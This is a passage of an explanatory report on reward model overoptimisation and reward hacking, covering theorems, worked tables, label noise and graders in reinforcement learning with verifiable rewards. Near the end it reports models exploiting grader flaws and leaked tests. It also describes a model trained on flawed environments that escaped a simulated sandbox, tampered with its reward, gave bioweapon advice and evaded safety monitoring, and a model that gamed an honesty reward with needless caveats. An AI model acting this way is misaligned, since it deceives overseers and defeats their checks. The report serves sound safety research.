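exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β).

When error and quality are independent, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality. Quality therefore shifts exactly as it would under a perfect reward model with the same β, and the error only adds to the KL. If quality is normal with variance 1, its average rises by 1/β, so a weaker penalty always gives better answers on average. Kwa and colleagues state more generally that if error is independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

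A similar result holds for a policy that accepts any answer that scores above a threshold, but only if the error's tail falls faster than every exponential curve. An exactly exponential tail gives an intermediate outcome. If the error's tail falls as exp(−x) and quality is normal with standard deviation 1, expected quality levels off at 1 as the threshold rises.

### The tails of two reward models

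To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens had one outlier and a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, but were still consistent with a light tail.

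Random samples rarely contain extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence they found was so unlikely under Llama that a policy producing it just 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. That is about the same divergence as best-of-n sampling with n at 1.7 million, yet it would raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search did not find the enormous scores at low KL divergence that the theorem requires.

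The researchers measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors, although a heavy-tailed error would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too. A sample of 30,000 would reveal large errors that occur once in 1,000 answers but would probably miss those that occur once in a million. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Scores from other reward models may also have different tails.

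### Error that depends on quality

If real reward models had light-tailed errors that were independent of quality, Gao and colleagues should not have seen quality decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are related, though they mention that the errors in OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than those in the open ones.

Even an unbiased reward model can give its highest scores to mediocre answers. In one counterexample, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores answers without error unless their quality is between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The average error is therefore zero at every level of quality. An answer can score 8 either by being eight standard deviations better than average or by being middling and having an error of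 about 7, which is three and a half standard deviations. The second is far more likely, so nearly all very high scores belong to middling answers.

Answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, while those that score above 3 average 0.34. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because the best of the middling answers need the smallest error to reach an extreme score. Kwa and colleagues are still right that unlimited selection no longer brings unlimited quality.

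Dependence between error and quality matters because exp(U/β) splits into a factor for quality and a factor for error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives the error factor at each level of true quality and notes that it can dominate when the penalty is weak. For normal errors with variance s² at a given quality, this factor is exp(s²/2β²). Halving β doubles the quality exponent, V/β, but quadruples the error exponent. A strongly optimised policy therefore moves towards the answers with the least reliable scores, whatever their quality.

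Independence is the least realistic assumption in the reassuring theorem. A reward model has fewer examples of some kinds of answer than of others, and those answers may also be better or worse than average, so its error may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues found that relaxing the assumption in several natural ways makes the theorem false. In *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi propose a formal account that does not require independence.

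### Errors outside the training distribution

A reward model can also be almost perfect on its training data and wrong elsewhere, even without random error. Suppose an answer with an amount of detail x has quality x − 0.1x². The training answers all have x between 0 and 1, and the reward model fits a straight line to them, close to 0.9x. Within that range, its error is never more than 0.02.

| Detail x | Proxy score | True quality |
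|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 13.5 | −7.5 |

Optimising the proxy score improves quality at first, even well outside the training range, but quality peaks at x = 5 and eventually falls far below its starting level. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this kind of extremal failure, in which the neglected terms of a relationship are small in the observed region and large beyond it. Light optimisation may not reveal the failure. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), superficial signs of quality dominate the scores of language model outputs far from the training data.

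### Low average error and a bad policy

Optimisation can make a rare, overrated answer common, as in the earlier example of one flawed summary in 10,000. If that answer is also harmful, a reward model with a tiny average error can produce a policy far worse than the starting one.

Consider a starting policy with three possible answers. It gives a good one half the time, a harmful one once in 10,000 times, and a mediocre one otherwise. Their true qualities are 1, −10 and 0. The reward model scores the good and mediocre answers correctly but gives the harmful one a 2. Its average error is 12/10,000, or 0.0012. The best policy under a KL penalty then depends on β as follows:

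| Penalty β | Share of harmful answers | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.13% | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 81% | −8.0 |
| 0.05 | Nearly 100% | −10.0 |

Quality rises and then collapses because the one large error is on the worst answer. This happens even though the error never exceeds 12 and so has no heavy tail.

Better training data would help only up to a point. As with the earlier bound kε, the average error can grow by no more than the factor by which answers become likelier. Here that factor is at most exp(2/β), because the scores span 2 points. At β = 0.5 this limit is about 55, so a low training error is a useful guarantee. At β = 0.05 it is about 2 × 10¹⁷, and no achievable training error would be low enough to guarantee much. Without a penalty there is no limit, and an arbitrarily small average error is compatible with the worst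 possible policy.

In tasks with many steps, a small reward error in one place can be enough to make the highest-scoring policy a bad one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can move to a goal with a large reward M, or stay in a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. The proxy reward is correct except in this intermediate state, where it gives M/20. Each visit to the goal is followed by a long wait elsewhere. If the round trip takes 1,000 steps, going to the goal earns about M/1,000 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns M/20. The policy with the highest average proxy reward therefore never goes to the goal.

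### Features that the proxy omits

Raising a score can also cause harm when the score is exactly right about everything it measures, if raising it uses up something it doesn't measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values. The model represents the limits on users' attention and screen space by requiring the squares of the values to sum to at most 100.

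The first two features are easier to measure, so the designers use only those as the proxy. With invented starting values, optimisation could proceed like this:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

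The early trade-offs are worthwhile because revenue and engagement start very low. Later ones give up a lot of diversity and well-being for a small increase in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every feature omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little more to raise the proxy score.

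Their main theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee this will make things arbitrarily bad. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction eventually leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough. The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns, as each further gain in one feature is worth less or requires giving up more of the others.

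The theorem also depends on competition between features. Raising the proxy does not harm an omitted feature that the system cannot affect. In one variant of the model, the system must hold the omitted features constant, so every gain in a suitable proxy also raises true utility. In another, people regularly replace the proxy with one based on the features that matter most at the time. This can also guarantee improvement, provided the system changes the world slowly and does not waste resources. Both remedies require people to know which features they left out.

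### Why almost every proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Such a proxy would always be safe to optimise, even if it were imperfect. They proved that over all possible policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases: either one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal, or both rank all policies in the same order.

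Three answers are enough to see why. Let their true rewards be 1, 0.5 and 0, and their proxy rewards 1, 0.8 and 0. The proxy ranks the answers correctly. But compare a policy that always gives the middle answer with one that gives the best answer 70% of the time and the worst 30% of the time:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle answer | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 70% best, 30% worst | 0.7 | 0.7 |

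Moving from the mixed policy to the middle answer raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A similar switch is possible whenever the proxy scores the middle answer anywhere other than halfway between the other two. To rule this out, the proxy must get the relative sizes of the gaps right as well as the order, and random label noise usually distorts those gaps.

Skalse and colleagues found that more proxies can be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. In one example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean out of three equally important ones, and cannot choose at random. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either of them. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The general result still holds among policies that score close to the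 maximum if those policies can vary continuously.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if any harmful change in policy is possible, even if optimisation would not make that change. In the example with three answers, the policy that maximises the proxy always gives the best answer, so full optimisation does no harm. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers built imperfect proxies for nine settings, and optimisation led to reward hacking in five.

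*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, and reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the starting one. By this definition, independent normal error does not cause reward hacking, but the neglected curve, the rare harmful answer and the omitted features in the examples above can.

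### A geometric account of the turn

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) found that the rise and fall in quality occurs with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of rewards. The paper explains this geometrically. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies form a shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction across it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best policies for the two rewards diverge once optimisation reaches a face on which the rewards disagree.

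An example with two actions illustrates how score and quality can diverge. Let x and y be the frequencies of the actions, each between 0 and 1. The proxy reward is 2x + y and the true reward is 2x − y, so raising x increases both rewards, while raising y increases the proxy but lowers the true reward. Starting from x = y = 0, the steepest increase in the proxy raises x twice as fast as y.

| Position | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
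|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge of the square | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Corner | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Until the policy reaches the edge, the benefit from x outweighs the harm from y. At the edge, x cannot rise any further, so the policy can increase the proxy only by increasing y, and the true reward falls. The proxy's formula is the same throughout and contains no random error. The true reward starts to fall because the policy has used up the improvements that raise both rewards.

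### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward depends only on the outcome. They ask how many bits of information about the designer's true preferences the proxy must contain for the result to be acceptable.

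In Marklund and colleagues' model, incompetence is fairly safe, and the danger comes from competence with the wrong goal. A robot that moves without any information about its surroundings or its task will probably fall over and do little damage. A highly capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values of these two cases.

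The required information is at least

bits ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. It is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins, the first with a chance of heads equal to the threshold and the second with a chance slightly above the arbitrary-goal result.

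The division by p accounts for the alternatives the agent needs, because the outcomes that the proxy ranks highest will usually be impossible in the actual environment. If one outcome in a million is possible, the agent will typically go about a million places down the proxy's list before it finds one it can achieve, so the proxy has to be right about most of that list.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a comparison value of 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each human comparison supplies at most one bit, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million comparisons, about 36 times the number in the Reddit summarisation dataset. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for an agent that maintains a company's software. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might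 have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. D grows only with the logarithm of how rare acceptable outcomes are, so it reaches terabytes only if acceptable outcomes are astronomically rare among all conceivable ones.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. But reward models rely on similar answers tending to have similar quality. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, with independence only between groups. The same formula then applies, with p as the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. The extended result still assumes that a reward model can't learn general rules that apply across groups.

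Even a poor proxy can be useful if it is optimised less. Under a mild condition, Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty give a better result than acting without information. They call this Goldilocks' law. The proof does not show how to find that strength, or whether a particular reward model is one of those proxies.

The selection model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has a similar structure but does not predict catastrophe. Its starting policy chooses among relevant answers without regard to quality, so its results are average, and a useless proxy leaves them average. Marklund and colleagues assume that uninformed behaviour is much better than an arbitrary outcome, so optimisation can make results much worse. Language models are closer to their case in this respect, because a model trained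 on human text already gives far better answers than an arbitrary string of tokens.

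## How the number and noisiness of labels change the decline

A reward model trained on few labels, or on many wrong ones, makes larger errors for an optimiser to exploit. The harm depends on both the error rate and whether the model repeats the same mistake every time it scores the same answer.

### Frozen and redrawn noise

Two graders can each accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones but make different kinds of errors. Suppose one is a distracted person who judges every submission afresh and makes a mistake one time in ten, so the same answer may be accepted once and rejected the next time. The other is a program that always accepts the same 10% of wrong answers and always rejects the same 10% of correct ones. A test on a random sample of answers would show the same error rates for both.

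When the person grades, any wrong answer earns 0.1 on average, even if the policy keeps repeating it, and a correct answer earns 0.9, so searching longer can't find a wrong answer that does better. When the program grades, some wrong answers earn 1 every time, as much as any correct answer, so a policy that finds one gets no higher reward by switching to a correct answer.

Noise that is redrawn each time an answer is scored mainly slows training. An update based on a handful of answers may be in the wrong direction, so the policy needs more samples before the averages show which answers are better. Best-of-n sampling is a partial exception because it scores each answer only once, so a lucky score wins under either kind of noise. Scoring every answer several times and averaging would reduce the error in a person's scores but not in a program's, because the program makes the same error each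 time.

Random labelling errors become fixed once a reward model learns them. If a rater clicks the wrong button once, training builds the effect into the network's weights, and the network then gives the same answer the same score every time. Any averaging therefore has to happen earlier, across the training labels. If a score rests on m independent labels, its typical error is proportional to 1/√m. Among 1,000 equally good answers with normally distributed errors, the top-scoring one is overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations, and among a million by about 4.9. Four times as many labels would halve either overestimate. Pan and colleagues likewise argue that policy optimisation amplifies the errors a reward model has memorised.

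### The same experiment with and without flipped labels

Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on labels without noise. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped. They chose 25% because human raters often disagree at about that rate. The flips only roughly imitate human disagreement, because they affect clear and close pairs alike, while raters disagree mostly on close pairs.

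The gold score came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy answered instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset, and the gold model labelled pairs of its answers. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and were normally trained on 46,000 prompts for five passes. The policy was then optimised against the proxies with best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500 (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats), and with PPO for 3,000 steps.

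They also trained ensembles of five proxies. The five learned from the same data, including the wrong labels, and differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores in three ways, illustrated below with an answer that four proxies score 1 and the fifth scores 6.

| Rule | Combined score | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
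| Mean | Average of the five | 2 |
| Worst case | Lowest of the five | 1 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | Average minus λ times the variance | 0, with λ = 0.5 |

If all five proxies scored a rival answer 1.8, the mean would still select the answer that one proxy overrates, while the other two rules would select the rival.

Label noise had its clearest effect in best-of-n sampling with ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies whose scores were averaged. The gold score declined within the tested range of n when 25% of the labels were flipped, but not when the labels were clean. The policy, proxy size and range of n were the same in both cases, so the flipped labels probably caused the decline. With the two more cautious rules for combining the proxies' scores, the gold score did not decline with either set of labels.

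Label noise hurt single proxies more than ensembles. At the end of the search, the ensembles' gold score was about 30% higher than the average single proxy's with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Unless the noise improved the ensembles, it must have cut the single proxies' average final score by at least a quarter.

Flipped labels made the five proxies disagree much more in their scores even before optimisation. When PPO then maximised the mean score, the variance between proxies grew by a factor of almost 3 with clean labels and about 2.5 with noisy ones, so the policy was moving towards answers that some proxies scored far higher than others did. With the uncertainty penalty, the variance in the noisy case grew by only about 20%. Errors that stay the same during optimisation would produce this pattern, since a policy can't learn to exploit noise that is redrawn for every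 score. However, a mistake that all five proxies learned from the same labels doesn't show up in the variance.

With PPO and no KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 stopped it. A single proxy trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2, and its final gold score was noticeably worse. More data and larger proxies also improved the results, and ensembles improved them further in each case.

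Coste and colleagues tested only one nonzero noise rate, so their results cannot show how the decline grows with noise. Im and Li covered a range of noise rates for DPO and similar methods, but they measured only how often a policy ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that, for DPO, this kind of ranking accuracy has almost no relation to the quality of the answers a policy writes.

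### How much improvement M comparisons can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias, asks how much true quality can rise when a developer has M comparisons and allows the policy a KL divergence of at most K. Their model is a selection problem. There is a large stock of possible answers, whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the stock suitable. The developer chooses the pairs to compare without knowing anyone's quality scores or the prompt to come. The average gain over the starting policy then satisfies

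gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof gives two upper limits on the gain, and the lower one applies. The first is the earlier result that a KL budget of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), whatever the data. The second depends on the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so choosing one of those yields average quality. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact quality of the 2pM answers, the policy could only return the best of them, so the gain is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)), the bound for the best of 2pM normal draws.

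Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this bound. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which gives a complete ranking if the labels are clean. For each prompt, the policy draws about exp(K) of the suitable answers and returns the highest-ranked. Its gain is roughly σ√(2 × min(K, log(p√M))) when both K and the number of suitable answers are large. Since log √M is half of log M, this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

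The same upper bound holds if the labels are random draws from the Bradley–Terry formula. The construction also still works, with each answer ranked by the share of its comparisons that it wins. As the number of answers grows, each one is compared with more others, so luck averages out, though very slowly in the proof. If the noise scale (the amount by which the formula divides quality gaps) equals σ, the proof's allowance for ranking mistakes drops below one standard deviation only with more than 10³⁵ answers. The theorem therefore shows that noise doesn't change the eventual rate of growth, but it gives little idea of the effect of noise at realistic dataset sizes.

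### Testing the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

The experiment used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and Qwen3 networks with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A small language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 user prompts, and these were paired into 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy trained for a single pass on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. The experiment then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

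The noisy version used the Bradley–Terry labels mentioned earlier, 33.6% of which differed from the clean ones. The team drew each label once and kept it. The noise rate is higher than the 25% in Coste and colleagues' experiment, but the noise is probably milder because labels are less likely to flip when the score gap is large. With a gap of 3, a label flips only 5% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula, compared with 25% when flips ignore the gap.

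The researchers fitted four curves to the peak gains of ten proxies. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve accounts for.

| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The gain clearly grows much more slowly than M or its square root. It is harder to tell whether it follows √(log M) or log M, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons each is nearly a straight-line function of the other. Tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with clean labels but could not distinguish the two curves for the smallest. The fit was worse with noisy labels, and Aouad and colleagues suggest that the noise takes more comparisons to average out.

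### How far to optimise

The formula implies a KL budget of about log(pM). A smaller budget gives up some improvement that the data could support, while a larger one adds no further improvement. In best-of-n sampling, KL grows with log n, so n should rise in proportion to the number of comparisons. The table uses p = 1%.

| Comparisons | Useful KL in nats | Matching n | Upper bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
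| 10,000 | 5.3 | 550 | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 5,400 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 54,000 | 4.5σ |

Ten times the data justifies ten times as many samples but raises the bound on the gain by less than a fifth.

Flipping 25% of labels at random quadruples the number needed for close pairs, as noted earlier, and this gives a rough estimate of the effect of noise. If 100,000 noisy comparisons are as informative as 25,000 clean ones, the useful KL falls by log 4, or 1.4 nats, and the matching n falls to about 1,400. The bound on the gain drops only from 3.9σ to 3.5σ. By this estimate, a developer with noisy labels loses a little by stopping at the right point, but may lose a lot by optimising as far as clean labels would have allowed. The single proxies in Coste and colleagues' experiment lost at least a quarter of their final score at a fixed n of 12,500.

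This selection model does not predict a decline. Its ideal proxy gives an average score to answers it has no information about, so optimising too far brings no benefit but does no harm. True quality falls when a network gives high scores to unfamiliar answers based on little evidence, and the selection model does not include this error.

Like Marklund and colleagues' theorem, the model assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent. Taken literally, comparisons then give the policy no information about answers outside the dataset. Yet every test answer in the experiment responded to a new prompt, so all the measured gain came from generalising. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, and developers cannot measure it directly. The experiment therefore supports the slow growth but not the mechanism in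 the proof. The team did not train a policy either. They imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting the fixed pool of 8,192 answers as a KL penalty would, and the results were similar.

A developer who doesn't know p could still find the best n for a small dataset and scale it up in proportion to the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues' curves were flat near the peak, so a moderate error in n should reduce performance only slightly.

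### Graders with known error rates

Many newer training runs replace the reward model with a grader, such as a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Graders also make mistakes, and simple algebra shows when a policy can learn despite them.

Let the grader give a reward of 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Its true-positive rate, TPR, is the chance that it accepts a correct answer, and its false-positive rate, FPR, is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. These chances are also the average rewards, so correct answers earn more than wrong ones by

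J = TPR − FPR.

If a share c of the policy's answers is correct, the average reward is

c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR = FPR + J × c.

With both rates fixed, the policy can raise its reward only by changing c. More correct answers raise the reward if J is positive and lower it if J is negative. If J = 0, the reward carries no information about correctness. When both kinds of error have the same rate e, J equals 1 − 2e, which is also the factor by which random flips shrink a preference's distance from 50%.

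*Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies this to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm. GRPO draws several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. After this adjustment, the average gap between correct and wrong answers is

J / √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of answers that the grader accepts. The denominator is always positive, so noise changes the speed of learning but reverses its direction only if J falls below zero.

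The denominator does make one kind of error more costly than the other on hard questions.

| Grader | J | Gap when 50% of answers are correct | Gap when 1% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| Rejects 10% of correct answers | 0.9 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Both | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

When only 1% of answers are correct and a grader accepts 10% of the wrong ones, about 91% of the answers it rewards are wrong. The policy still moves in the right direction on average, but the signal is much weaker. On easy questions, rejecting correct answers does more damage than accepting wrong ones.

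### Training with flipped rewards

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested a range of error rates on programming tasks, with unit tests supplying the reward. The table shows some of the results, with J calculated from the two rates.

| Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Peak unit-test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.892 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.896 |
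| 5% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.869 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.851 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.781 |

The peak reward hardly changed until J was small, as the algebra suggests. But each setting used the same single random seed, so differences of one or two hundredths mean little. Peak scores also hide instability, because each is the best of about 25 evaluations in a run. At J = 0 the grader gave no information about correctness, so the 0.781 in that row must come from elsewhere. Possible sources are the starting policy's own ability, the choice of the best evaluation, and a penalty for badly formatted answers. The paper also warns against concluding from swapped pairs of rates that one kind of error is generally worse.

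*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the optimistic reading of such experiments. In one earlier study, language models improved even though up to 40% of their rewards were flipped at random. The paper objects that the rule-based graders used in practice are deterministic, so they give the same verdict on the same answer every time. Practitioners therefore mostly face frozen noise, not the redrawn noise that the study tested. According to the paper, another result seemed to show robustness because the supposedly noisy dataset still contained correct annotations. On data that the paper describes as truly noisy, adaptive clipping and dynamic sampling, two refinements meant to stabilise training, did no better than plain GRPO.

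If an answer key lists a wrong answer to a question, the grader rejects the correct answer every time and accepts the wrong one every time, so drawing more samples cannot average the error away. If the listed answer is an arbitrary number, the policy will rarely produce it and will learn little from the question. If it is a common mistake, the policy will produce it often and learn it. Only what the policy learns from other questions counteracts this, even when J is well above zero across the whole dataset.

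### When the policy finds what the grader wrongly accepts

The condition J > 0 assumes a constant false-positive rate. A frozen grader's false-positive rate is an average over the wrong answers the policy currently gives, so it can change as training changes those answers.

Suppose a policy makes an honest attempt at a coding task 99.9% of the time and uses a trick that always fools the grader the other 0.1%. Honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. The grader accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of honest failures, so an honest attempt earns 0.305 on average and the trick earns 1. If training changes only how often the policy uses the trick, the best policy under a KL penalty depends on β as follows:

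| Penalty β | Use of the trick | Accepted by the grader | Actually correct | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 31% | 30% | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 3% | 33% | 29% | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 51% | 66% | 15% | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.03% | −0.10 |

A developer who checked the grader before training would measure J at 0.85 and expect steady progress. J then falls during training, even though the grader never changes, because the policy's remaining mistakes are increasingly the ones that the grader accepts. If the grader instead accepted every wrong answer with the same 5% chance, redrawn each time, the policy could not find wrong answers that were more likely to be accepted.

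Graders have weaknesses of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) includes a response that repeats an empty answer box dozens of times. A rule-based check marked it wrong, but a language model grader marked it right. Any policy can learn to write such a response without doing any mathematics.

Tasks in which a model works with files and tools give it more ways to earn reward without solving the problem. Developers call such a task, together with its tools and grader, an environment. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes merged across 114 environment repositories during one large training run. The environments had been audited beforehand, but the paper describes training as the real test, because increasingly capable models were then trying to maximise the reward. One public set of programming tasks revealed the names of hidden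 tests in its feedback. Another exposed the official solution in the project's version history. Other environments had faults that gave the model no advantage, such as empty problem descriptions. Those faults mostly waste training time, much as random noise does, whereas a leaked answer lets the model earn reward by looking it up.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) searched for such openings before training, using a separate model to attack each environment. The gaps it found were closed, and the process was repeated until it found no more. The search uncovered many exploits that nobody had noticed during earlier training. Training may still expose exploits that the search missed, because the policy makes far more attempts and may be more capable than the attacker.

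### Training on flawed environments

In the experiments above, wrong labels and flipped rewards affected how well a policy did its task. Exploitable flaws in training environments can also change how a model behaves elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company deliberately trained one of its large models on 80 real environments that either models had exploited in at least one earlier training run or reviewers had found to be exploitable.

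Anthropic then placed the model in simulations where another language model supplied the results of every action. Some were based on security incidents from the summer of 2026. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It would tamper with its own reward function and give advice on making biological weapons when a grader rewarded that. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

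The comparison with the earlier version suggests that the training is a likely cause. Training another model on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would better isolate the effect of the flaws. All of the behaviour occurred in simulation, and environments like these 80 normally make up a much smaller part of training. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only source of such behaviour.

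Weaker versions of the problem occurred in ordinary training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of a training run after its model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats. When the company paused changes to its training environments for about a month that spring, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for exploits, broken tasks or wrong settings. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

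## Which human biases reward models absorb and optimisation enlarges

A preference that raters share is harder to remove than a leak of answers in a training environment. Developers can repair the leak once someone finds it, but the preference is part of the judgements that the reward model is meant to learn. Researchers have tracked several such preferences through training by measuring how often raters choose answers with a certain feature, how strongly the reward model's scores rise with that feature, and how much of it the optimised policy produces.

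A weak human preference can grow both when the reward model is fitted and when the policy is optimised, even if training works as intended. Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 56% of the time, and only length predicts their choices. The best-fitting reward model then scores the longer answer 0.24 higher in every pair. With a KL penalty of β = 0.04, the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.24/0.04), or about 400.

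### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured length at all three steps. It used human comparisons from WebGPT, technical questions from Stack Exchange with users' votes as labels, and dialogues from RLCD. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one under a prompt for good answers and the other under a prompt for bad ones, and the prompt determined the label.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the labels | Correlation between score and length | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
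|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

If scores and lengths were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.72 between them would mean that the longer of two answers gets the higher score about 76% of the time. WebGPT's raters chose the longer one only 56% of the time.

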